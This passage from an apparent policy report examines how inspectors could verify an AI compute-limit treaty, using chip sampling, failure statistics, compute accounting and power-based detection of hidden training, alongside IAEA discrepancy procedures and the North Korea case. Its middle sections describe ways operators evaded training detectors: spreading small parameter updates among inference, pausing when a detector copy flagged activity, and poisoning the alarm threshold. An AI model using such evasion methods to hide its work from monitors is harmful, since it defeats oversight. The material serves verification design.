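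At larger sites, the same percentage error can hide much more compute. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting 10^24 unexplained FLOP, with a 1 percent false alarm probability, inspectors would need to estimate a site's compute with a standard deviation below about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If their standard deviation were 5 percent, they could do this only at sites with fewer than about 1,800 H100s, assuming 40 percent utilization over 90 days. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the standard deviation would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 15 times the draft treaty's ceiling on a training run. Shorter accounting periods would not solve this if inspectors misjudged utilization in the same direction every time.

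A balance of total computation is therefore too crude to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP at a large data center, unless the estimates become far more precise than 5 percent. One missing tool is a way to calculate the best utilization a workload could achieve and the power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Their study covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so 3,200 chips for 90 days would be near the bottom of its range and 320 chips would be well below it.

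Inspectors could also reduce the amount they have to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which operators switch off hardware that inspectors can't adequately monitor, and inspectors continuously verify that it stays off. Chips known to be off add no error to the estimate. Without such a check, an operator could explain away a large amount of computation by claiming that its chips had been idle or had repeated work after a crash. These claims are often true but easy to abuse, like the waste entries at a nuclear plant.

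### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip to detect a large loss. Suppose a register lists N chips, of which d are missing, and inspectors look for n of them chosen at random. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them do is about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectorate is willing to accept a chance β of missing the gap entirely, the number it must check is

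n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Inspectors can calculate how many chips to check with the formula the IAEA uses for nuclear items. If 3,200 of 100,000 listed chips are missing, they need to check about 94 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 320 are missing, they need to check about 930. If 16 are missing (the draft treaty's threshold for a monitored cluster), they need to check about 17,000.

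The formula holds only if inspectors always detect a missing chip when they check for it. The replica servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme had genuine serial-number stickers, so checking more stickers would not have exposed them. If a check exposes half of all decoys, inspectors need to sample about twice as many chips. Like nuclear inspectors, they could combine methods, reading serial numbers on many chips and running a computation on a few.

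Honest mistakes are a bigger complication. If 1 percent of the register's entries were wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 94 would include at least one wrong entry about 61 percent of the time, even if nobody had diverted any chips. Inspectors would then need a second, larger sample to see how common the errors were. In a sample of 1,000 chips, they should find about 10 wrong entries if all the errors are innocent and about 42 if 3,200 chips are also missing, a difference that is easy to see. If only 320 chips are missing, they should find about 13, which could easily happen by chance with none missing. To detect a loss that small, inspectors would need a much more accurate register or would have to trace each wrong entry to its cause.

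The inspectorate should draw its sample from the whole national register, not from each site separately. Suppose 100 sites have 1,000 chips each and are each missing 32. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss at each site, inspectors would have to check about 90 chips per site, or 9,000 in all. Checking 94 chips drawn from the combined list would give them the same chance of detecting the national loss of 3,200. But those 94 chips would be spread over about 60 sites, and inspectors would have to reach those sites before the operator could fill the gaps.

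Sampling from the register cannot reveal chips that the operator never listed. To find those, inspectors would have to choose chips on the data center floor and check whether they are in the register. Neither method covers chips in an undeclared building.

### When failures are too frequent

Inspectors can also test claims of chip failure statistically, but only if they know what failure rate to expect. Suppose 5 percent of chips fail each year and the failures are independent. A site with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69. An operator who falsely reported 320 extra failures would report about 5,320 in total, more than four standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance.

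In practice, inspectors would not know the rate so precisely. If they knew only that it was between 4 and 6 percent, an honest site might have anywhere from 4,000 to 6,000 failures, and 320 false ones would not stand out. To detect those clearly, inspectors would have to know the expected rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. An operator who falsely added 3,200 failures would be much easier to catch, since its total would be at least 7,200 even at a true rate of 4 percent. Failure statistics could therefore be useful under an agreement with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP but would contribute little under one with a ceiling of 10^24.

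Failures may not be independent either, because a cooling fault or a bad batch can destroy many chips at once. If chips always failed in groups of eight, the average number of failures would still be 5,000, but the standard deviation would rise from 69 to about 195. An excess of 320 would then be less than two standard deviations, even if inspectors knew the failure rate exactly.

### Small differences over time and across sites

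Someone who takes chips or plutonium slowly can stay below the alarm limit in every period. Nuclear inspectors therefore also add up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of periods. The total from a steady loss grows in proportion to the number of periods, so it eventually becomes large enough to distinguish from error.

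Suppose the site with 100,000 chips expects 1,250 failures a quarter, with a standard deviation of 35, and its operator falsely reports 40 extra failures each quarter and moves those chips elsewhere. In a single quarter, the excess is slightly more than one standard deviation. After eight quarters, the operator has taken 320 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. By then the standard deviation of the total is about 99, so the expected excess is 3.2 standard deviations. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations, inspectors would have a somewhat better than even chance of noticing at that point, which may be too late.

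Adding results across sites can make removals much easier to detect. Suppose the operator in the earlier case, which removes 20 chips from each of 250 sites, reports them as failed, and that every site has 2,000 chips. At a single site, where 100 failures would be expected, the excess is about two standard deviations. Across all the sites, it is 5,000 chips, or about 32 standard deviations.

More tests also mean more false alarms. An inspectorate that tested 250 sites every quarter would run 1,000 tests a year. If each test had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it should expect about ten a year even if every operator were honest. Retesting a running total each quarter also gives an honest operator repeated chances to cross the limit by accident. The inspectorate would have to set its limits for the whole series of tests, and these higher limits would let slightly larger thefts pass.

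A large cumulative total does not prove that anyone stole chips, because an error in the expected failure rate also accumulates. If the true rate at the 250 sites were 6 percent instead of 5, the sites would report 5,000 extra failures even if every report were true. As with the waste at Tokai, inspectors would have to find the source of the excess, in this case by examining a sample of the dead chips.

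## Reclassified workloads and repurposed clusters

An operator can switch a cluster from serving customers to training a model without moving any hardware, so inspectors could find every registered chip in its declared rack and still miss a violation. They would look for such a switch mainly through compute accounting. If the accounts don't add up, the operator may say it reclassified the cluster, meaning it moved the cluster from one declared category of use to another. This may well be true, since a company with few customers at night has good reason to use its chips for something else.

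### Compute accounting step by step

To find how much compute is unexplained, inspectors start with the cluster's rated capacity over a period, then subtract the capacity that sat idle and the declared work they have confirmed. The table applies this to a hypothetical cluster of 5,000 H100s over 90 days. Its operator declared a dozen permitted training runs totaling 10^25 FLOP.

| Entry | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Remainder (10^24 FLOP) |
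|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity | 39 | 39 |
| Idle for 10 percent of the time | −4 | 35 |
| Declared training that inspectors confirmed | −10 | 25 |
| Chips reached only 43 percent of rated speed when busy | −20 | 5 |
| Recomputation to save memory | −3.3 | 1.7 |
| Work lost in crashes | −0.6 | 1.1 |

After the first four lines, the cluster has performed about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and its operator has declared only 10^25. The difference is five times the draft treaty's ceiling for a single training run, but it could have innocent causes.

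Chips fall short of their rated speed because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. This shortfall is the largest entry after the rated capacity and one of the hardest to check. At this cluster, an error of three percentage points in estimating it would equal the whole training limit.

Recomputation is a common way to save memory. In each training step, the software runs data forward through the model and then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and an operator short of memory can discard these and calculate them again. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at twice the computation of the forward pass. If the forward pass takes one unit of computation, a normal step takes three, and repeating the whole forward pass adds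 a fourth. An operator that declares only the operations the training method requires would then report 10^25 FLOP for a run in which its chips executed 1.33 × 10^25. An agreement could prevent this discrepancy by stating which of the two figures operators must report.

Crashes also waste work. If a run saves its progress every two hours and crashes once a day, it loses about an hour a day on average, or 4 percent.

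Failed runs and debugging would have to account for the remaining 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 7 percent of the cluster's total compute, which seems plausible for a team that abandons some experiments and tests its code with short jobs. However, 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is also slightly more than the largest training run the draft treaty allows.

Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. Recomputation is a setting in the code, so inspectors can confirm it by running the code. A crash should leave an error in the log, followed by a restart from a saved copy of the model. An abandoned run also leaves saved copies, unless the operator deleted them. Debugging may leave almost no record, which makes it a convenient excuse for a violator. A violator could also record a successful secret run as a failure. Requiring operators to log failed runs when they happen, and to keep the last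 saved copy, would make this harder.

### Workloads that fit more than one label

An operator and an inspector may agree on what the chips did but disagree about what to call it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is the same kind of computation as serving customers, so an operator could honestly log it as inference and log only the adjustments as training. Writing takes about a quarter of the computation if the operator trains on every answer, and about 57 percent if it trains on one in four. In the second case, an inspector who counted the whole process as training would find more than twice as much training as the operator declared.

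Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can grow into a large training run. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training after about 240 billion tokens. A company that adapts the model to a customer's documents might use a billion tokens, less than half a percent of the limit. But if it keeps training the same copy for one customer after another, it will cross the limit after about 240 such jobs, none of which looks unusual in the log. To detect this, the accounts would have to track the total further training of each model as well as the compute used by each job.

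A cluster can also switch between two uses each day. Suppose 1,000 H100s serve customers by day and train a model for eight hours each night. At 40 percent utilization, the training run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 87 nights. An inspector who visited during working hours would see only inference, and the cluster's monthly average power use might not look unusual.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what a cluster can do, so that less depends on how it is labeled. Operators would divide the chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. To repurpose the cluster, someone would have to change the network equipment, which inspectors could watch for with cameras. The limits might rule out permitted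 services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication might get around them. A single pod could also break a strict agreement, because 128 H100s at 40 percent utilization would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, four times the draft treaty's limit for further training.

### Telling training from inference

Several teams tested in 2026 whether an outside observer can recognize training without seeing the code. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100. They found that training stands out mainly because power dips briefly at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this update. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already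 provide, such as temperature, power and memory use.

A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run, in which the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they used a simulation.

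| Study | Test conditions | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 running 17 AI models and 25 other programs | 97% of work classified correctly | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
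| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

In both experiments on real chips, the disguise hardest to detect was training only a small set of added parameters and spreading the updates among long stretches of genuine inference. In the test that produced the 43 percent result, Rahman and Tajdari also let the evader study the inner workings of an earlier version of their detector. In another test, the evader ran a copy of the detector and paused training whenever the copy flagged its activity. Once the researchers trained the detector on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Inspectors would be in a weaker position, because a state that invented a new disguise would have no reason to give them examples.

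Honest operators would also trigger alarms, because Rahman and Tajdari's detector labeled other work as training about 3 percent of the time. Software the operator controls could also falsify the readings their method uses, so the chips would need tamper-proof hardware to protect those readings. An external probe avoids that problem, but inspectors would need physical access to install and guard it.

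Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more computation. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In the simulated data center, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step worked well as a disguise. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this on a small real model, it needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to learn as much. At that rate, hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP from the power meter would take between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and the added computation would make the run harder to hide in the accounts. The increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

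Network traffic may help identify training when many chips work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes using measurements from the chips or from network switches to look for the communication patterns of large-scale training. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of training that was spread over several chips, even when it was disguised, and attribute this partly to the traffic between chips. They tested at most eight chips in one machine, so it is unclear how well the result would hold for thousands of chips in several buildings.

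None of these detectors can show that the work was meant to produce a model. A building's power draw can also rise and fall about once a second because customers' requests arrive at regular intervals, a control system is cycling, or a program unrelated to AI is repeating the same calculation.

### Comparing a cluster with its declared work

Inspectors could instead record what the permitted work looks like and raise an alarm when the cluster does something else. Scher and Thiergart proposed this in 2024, with inspectors reviewing the code while they record. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested it on one H200 with a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of inference and idle time, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods of training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor,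 it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, inspectors watching 5,000 chips separately would get more than 13,000 alarms a day. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours, and it spent less than half an hour serving customers. The monitor raised no alarms during that half hour, but the test was so short that a true rate of six an hour would still be consistent with the result.

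The recordings can be wrong, whether or not anyone is dishonest. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. If inspectors forgot to record a permitted workload, an honest operator could look like a constant violator, although so many alarms would make the mistake obvious. Recordings from a single day also led to alarms on 29 percent of the same inference work on other days.

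A dishonest operator could corrupt the recordings by training while inspectors made them. Kimpson used some of the recordings to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods in that set raised the threshold enough that the monitor missed the best-hidden training entirely. The monitor raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem, and it still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the flaw either. Inspectors would have to test the monitor with hidden training that resembles what they are looking for.

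Even a reliable alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have a legitimate cause, such as an unintentional error or a necessary change to the workload. The monitor's alarm sounded almost constantly when the chip ran programs unrelated to AI. An operator that honestly reclassified a cluster and forgot to report it would set off the alarm too.

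### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check what a job really was by re-running part of it. The operator supplies the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. In a data center that both sides trust, inspectors load one saved copy, run the declared steps and compare the result with the next copy. They don't need to re-run every segment between saved copies, and can sample them as they would sample a chip register. If the operator invented 50 of 1,000 segments, re-running about 58 at random would give a 95 percent chance of including a false one.

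A match is good evidence that the declared code and data produce the declared model. It also gives inspectors the true number of operations, including any recomputation, and a fair estimate of how long the job should take. If the log shows a job occupied the cluster for ten days but the re-run implies six, the other four days go back into the unexplained remainder.

A match does not prove that the job ran on that cluster, in that period, or alone. An operator could submit the records of a run it had completed a year earlier and use the cluster for something else. To prevent this, inspectors could require a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, for each saved copy as soon as the operator makes it. The fingerprint would no longer match if someone replaced the file later. An operator might also design code or data to pass the check without doing the declared work, and Baker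 and colleagues list testing for such tricks as an unsolved research problem. Re-running also requires access to the code, which a state may refuse.

Re-running can make power readings more informative. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an operator could add before a chip used more energy than its declared work could explain. The energy per operation depends partly on the data. For 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an Nvidia A100. An operator can run its declared work on data that needs little energy, let inspectors assume it needed a lot, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is

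H = [(a − b) × D + E] / c

where D is the number of declared operations, a and b are the highest and lowest energy each could need, E is the uncertainty about energy for everything except computation, and c is the energy per hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the hidden work came to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity, which was possible because it used a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. An attack the researchers carried out hid work equal to 0.41 of that capacity. If inspectors re-run the declared work to learn how much energy it needs, the worst case falls to 0.34. With further favorable assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles a real language model, it falls to 0.059.

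The researchers did not extend their results from one chip to a data center. If the lowest fraction applied to the hypothetical cluster of 5,000 H100s, the meter could still miss about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's ceiling. Re-running also provides almost no benefit if inspectors don't know the chips' clock speed, because an operator can change the energy per operation by changing the speed and voltage. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method inspectors could use today to observe the clock speed.

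### Judging a claimed reclassification

Suppose an operator declared that a cluster serves customers, but the power record suggests that it has trained a model every night for six weeks. The operator replies that it reassigned the cluster to fine-tuning at night and that someone forgot to update the register. Inspectors could examine when the operator gave notice, whether the technical records and customer demand fit the explanation, and whether the same thing has happened before.

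A notice that reached the inspectorate before anyone asked a question is better evidence than an explanation given afterward, because the operator could not have invented it in response. A useful notice would name the model, the dates and the expected computation. Otherwise, a violator could routinely announce that all its clusters may do "mixed work" and cite the announcement whenever inspectors noticed something. Late notice alone is weak evidence of cheating, since the engineers who reassign chips may not be the people who file declarations. It can still be a breach, because 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would pass the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours.

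The operator's log should agree with records the operator does not control. If the log shows that fine-tuning began at 11:10 p.m. each night, the inspectors' own power meter should show a change at about that time. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the fine-tuning job and compare its power pattern with the one they recorded. The durations should also match, since a job that takes two hours in the re-run can't explain eight hours of activity every night. Inspectors should ask for the log before they share their own data, because an operator who has seen the meter's readings could write a false log to match them.

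Evidence of customer demand is most useful when an operator claims that suspected training was really inference. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If the operator says that a model with 70 billion parameters used 10^23 FLOP to serve customers, those customers should have sent and received about 700 billion tokens. Bills, request logs and outgoing network traffic should show activity on roughly that scale. A large shortfall would count against the explanation but would not refute it, because companies also run models for themselves, for example to test them or to write training data for other models. An operator that gives this explanation should be able to produce some of the text.

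Repeated labeling errors can strengthen a weak suspicion. If operators label workloads carelessly, some should record inference as training and others the reverse. An operator is harder to believe if its mistakes always move work into the less restricted category and it corrects them only when questioned. There can be an innocent reason, such as software that labels every new job "inference" unless someone changes the setting. Inspectors could ask the operator to fix the software and then check whether the same errors continue, since the software would no longer explain them.

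A state that controls the cloud company could fake much of this evidence by inventing customers, bills and internal logs. It would have more trouble faking records that inspectors already held, such as a notice with a date of receipt, the readings from a sealed meter, or the fingerprint of a saved model.

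## How nuclear inspectors sort and follow up discrepancies

For decades, the IAEA has dealt with nuclear records that don't match. Its staff use four terms for the problems they find: question, inconsistency, discrepancy and anomaly. These distinctions have led the IAEA to investigate similar problems in two separate ways.

### The four categories

"Discrepancy" has a narrower, technical meaning in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA glossary defines it as a mismatch within an operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between those documents and what inspectors, cameras and seals show. For example, it is a discrepancy if a plant's records list 40 containers and an inspector counts 39.

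An anomaly is an unusual condition that diversion or misuse might have caused, or any other problem that makes it harder for the IAEA to draw a conclusion about the state. The IAEA's examples include a large inventory difference, tampering with its equipment, refusal of access, and failure to follow agreed sampling methods. The IAEA also lists missing an inspection goal "regardless of the reason", so a flood that kept inspectors away from a plant could produce an anomaly even if nobody had done anything wrong.

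The terms "question" and "inconsistency" come from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can accept on top of its basic safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, the state also declares information such as its nuclear research, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its exports of certain equipment. A question is about whether this wider declaration is correct and complete. An inconsistency is a conflict involving the declared information, such as when trade records show exports that the state did not declare.

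With AI chips, a wrong count at a registered data center would be what nuclear inspectors call a discrepancy, while a large new power line to an unregistered building would raise a question.

*Unifying Questions, Inconsistencies, Discrepancies, and Anomalies* (Moran and Cooley, 2017) traces discrepancies and anomalies to checks of nuclear material accounts, and questions and inconsistencies to analysis of information about the state's nuclear activities as a whole. This division roughly follows the IAEA's goals. The agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear activities: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Accounts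 can help inspectors detect diversion, but a secret plant has no accounts to check.

Moran and Cooley object that the two processes assess similar types of information differently, and they recommend unifying them. Separate processes could miss a violation that leaves a small trace in each. For example, a few kilograms missing from a plant's accounts and an unexplained equipment purchase might each look minor to the person handling it. The IAEA now plans much of its work around the state as a whole. It reported that it had developed such plans for 131 states, which held 97 percent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements (IAEA, 2020).

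The 2022 glossary partly joins the two processes. It lists a question or inconsistency as a possible anomaly if follow-up has not resolved it. It also has a general term, "safeguards implementation issue", for anything that needs clarification or follow-up. IAEA staff assess whether each issue is a possible anomaly based on how much it affects their ability to draw a conclusion about the state. They can do this without first deciding whether anyone meant to cheat, which is usually what they know least about at that stage.

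### From the records to the Board

The table lists the ways the IAEA can follow up a problem, from the mildest to the most serious. Inspectors do not have to use every one. The Board in the last two rows is the Board of Governors, which is made up of representatives of member states.

| Step | Who decides | What closes the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Check the records and ask the operator | Inspectors | An explanation that the documents support |
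| Correct the accounts | The state, which submits the corrected figures | Records, reports and material agree |
| Measure again | Inspectors | The new result fits the declaration |
| Special report | The state, which must send one after certain events | The IAEA confirms what the report states |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | The IAEA requests it and the state provides it | The visit or samples answer the question |
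| Special inspection | The Director General requests it; the state agrees or the Board demands it | The extra information or samples remove the doubt |
| Report to the Board | The Director General reports and the Board rules | The state remedies the problem |

The first few steps are part of ordinary inspections. Under the standard agreement, inspectors on a routine visit may check the possible causes of material unaccounted for (MUF) and of differences between what one plant shipped and another received. An operator who has to explain a gap is therefore not under special suspicion. If inspectors find a defective container in a sample, they can draw a further sample to see how far the problem extends.

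Usually within 60 days of an inspection, the IAEA also sends the state a statement listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. Every quarter, it sends a list of international shipments for which the sender's and receiver's reports don't match. The list leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, which is 16 grams for plutonium. The same fraction of the 3,200 chips needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would be about six chips.

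A state must send a special report if it loses more material than a specified limit, or if something unexpectedly changes the seals or cameras. The rule lets an honest operator who breaks a seal by accident report it before an inspector finds it. It works less well against a dishonest operator, because the state writes the report. The IAEA can verify the report through a special inspection.

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit more places, including some without declared nuclear material, to resolve a question or inconsistency. They normally give at least 24 hours' written notice with their reasons. If they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. The state may ask for managed access, which protects commercial or other sensitive information, for example by covering equipment, but must still let inspectors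 resolve the question. In some cases where a state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, for instance at a neighboring location. The IAEA must report the result to the state within 30 days of establishing it.

A special inspection goes beyond the agreed number of routine visits or the places and information normally open to inspectors. The IAEA can ask for one if it considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate. It has to consult the state first, and any additional access requires the state's consent. If they disagree, they can use the dispute procedures in the safeguards agreement. If the Board decides that action is "essential and urgent", it can bypass these procedures and call on the state to act without delay.

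An explanation that inspectors accept is still subject to later review. A group of IAEA staff evaluates all the information about a state, internal committees review the group's findings, and the IAEA reviews its conclusion for each state every year. An explanation that seemed adequate for one plant could therefore be questioned again when someone compares it with evidence from elsewhere.

### How often the cause is innocent

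*Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a 1980s report by the American research center Pacific Northwest Laboratory, describes anomalies and discrepancies as normally having innocent causes, though its summary gives no figure for how often. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, similarly told members of the UN Security Council in April 1993 that reporting errors are common and that closer investigation is the usual way to clear them up (IAEA, 1993).

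Both statements are plausible and come from people close to the system, but neither is independent evidence of how often states cheat. An IAEA official who believes a convincing lie will record the cause as innocent. The low rate of proven diversion could therefore mean that diversion is rare or that states are skilled at explaining it away.

How the IAEA resolves problems matters, as well as how many it resolves. *Comparing Corrective Actions with Anomaly Resolution* (Harms and Smith, 1986) compares this work with quality control in manufacturing. A factory that finds a faulty part fixes it so that it can sell a good product. The product of safeguards is information, so resolving an anomaly is part of the product and needs its own quality checks. This would mean keeping a record of what the operator claimed and which evidence supported it. If an inspectorate corrected a chip register and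 deleted the old entry, nobody could later tell whether the correction was justified.

Some questions stay open because the state does not help to answer them. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) quotes the IAEA's finding that in 2012 several states did not cooperate enough to clarify or resolve its questions, including some about whether their declarations were correct or complete. It also says that some countries have long lacked proper national accounting systems. It urges the IAEA to name the states that delayed access or environmental sampling deliberately and without good reason. Limiting this to deliberate, unjustified delays is important because a government with a poor accounting system may answer late for the same reason that its figures were wrong.

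### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's case began with a mismatch in its first declaration. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late. The following month it declared its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, including the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

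*The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that North Korean officials showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium, only about 1 percent of a significant quantity. The officials said they had extracted it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990 and had not separated any more.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. The proportions of plutonium's isotopes (forms of the element with different atomic masses) depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. If the plutonium and the waste came from one operation, they should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel. From July 1992, inspectors found that they did not. The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and that there was waste inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the two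 materials to gloves from different pairs, each of which should have a partner somewhere. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so inspectors could not compare it with a significant quantity. The mismatch was still strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, because miscopying a weight does not change the isotopes in a tank. It was weaker evidence of why the declaration was wrong. The IAEA asked for operating records and explanations, took more samples, and began looking for the missing waste.

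Looking for waste made sense because it is so bulky. Blix told the Security Council members that a few kilograms of plutonium would be no larger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate, anyone who had secretly separated 8 kg would have had to store about 1,600 cubic meters of waste.

In September 1992, North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two sites at its Nyongbyon nuclear complex that the IAEA suspected of holding waste. The officials were convinced that one was unrelated to nuclear work, and the IAEA dropped it from the inquiry. The other seemed to be a one-story building containing military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower level, now hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Pictures from that autumn showed a third site, laid out like a waste store,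 that was being covered with earth. The road to it had disappeared, and there were new trees. According to Fischer, the United States supplied the images.

### The request for access

Blix first asked for the visits informally, at a meeting in Vienna that ended on December 1. He pressed North Korea's atomic energy minister to let officials return to the building, see the landscaped site and take samples at both. He relied on an earlier invitation to visit any site, declared or not, because the IAEA thought North Korea would accept a visit on those terms more easily than a special inspection, which the agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. The minister did not refuse, but he replied that taking samples would not be normal on such a visit.

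North Korea refused in the following weeks. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives its two main objections, that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The IAEA answered that its own samples had raised the doubt, that it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be, and that it had no interest in any military activity there. In January, inspectors spent nearly two weeks discussing the mismatch with North Korean experts, but did not get a satisfactory explanation or access to the sites.

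On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection. North Korea offered more talks instead. On February 25, the Board decided without a vote that access to the two sites and to additional information was essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea first replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors because of a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On March 12, it announced that it would leave the treaty. Four days later, it refused to receive any inspection team.

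Fischer mainly blames the long dispute on the attempted special inspection, a procedure he calls "very confrontational", and North Korea's refusal. Judging by the dates, the turning point seems to have come slightly earlier. North Korea had already objected on grounds of military secrecy and foreign intelligence before February 9, in response to the informal request. Until then, the two sides had mostly argued about samples and reactor records, which experts could in principle settle. Once the IAEA asked to enter two undeclared sites, based partly on American pictures, they were arguing about sovereignty. The formal request then brought that argument before the Board.

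A gentler request might not have changed the outcome. If North Korea was hiding plutonium, it had a reason to refuse any visit that could reveal the amount, whatever the IAEA called the visit. Waiting longer would also have given North Korea more time to alter the sites. Inspectors of AI chips would face a similar choice if they received intelligence about a possible undeclared data center, but chips are much easier to move than thousands of cubic meters of radioactive waste.

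### What the Board found

On April 1, 1993, less than eight weeks after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. Blix had reported to the Board on the grounds that North Korea had failed to cooperate, had refused to provide the information and access to sites covered by the special inspection, and had refused ordinary inspections. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and the Board reported both findings to the Security Council.

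The Board therefore did not have to determine how much plutonium was missing or why the declaration was wrong, which inspectors could not establish without the samples. However, a state that refused access to protect an innocent military secret in the same building could have received the same finding. The IAEA had offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples, which made the refusal harder to excuse.

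In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June but still rejected the special inspection. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) describes talks in Pyongyang that September, where IAEA officials tried to discuss the plutonium. The North Koreans declined and demanded that the IAEA admit to bias, apologize for the special inspection controversy and withdraw the Board's resolutions.

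The IAEA had hoped to reconstruct the reactor's history by examining its fuel as operators removed it. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel so hastily and haphazardly that this became virtually impossible. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for two new reactors and other benefits. The deal postponed full verification of the 1992 declaration until much of the reactor project was complete, which people at the time expected to take at least five to seven years. Fischer interprets this to mean that the United States could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but could not accept its making more.

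The IAEA and North Korea held 17 rounds of technical talks under this arrangement without progress on the main issues. In September 2000, the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the declaration, but North Korea would not discuss a plan for this work. North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave in December 2002. In a later account of the dispute, the IAEA acknowledged that it had never been able to verify that the declaration was correct and complete.

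## Clarification requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention

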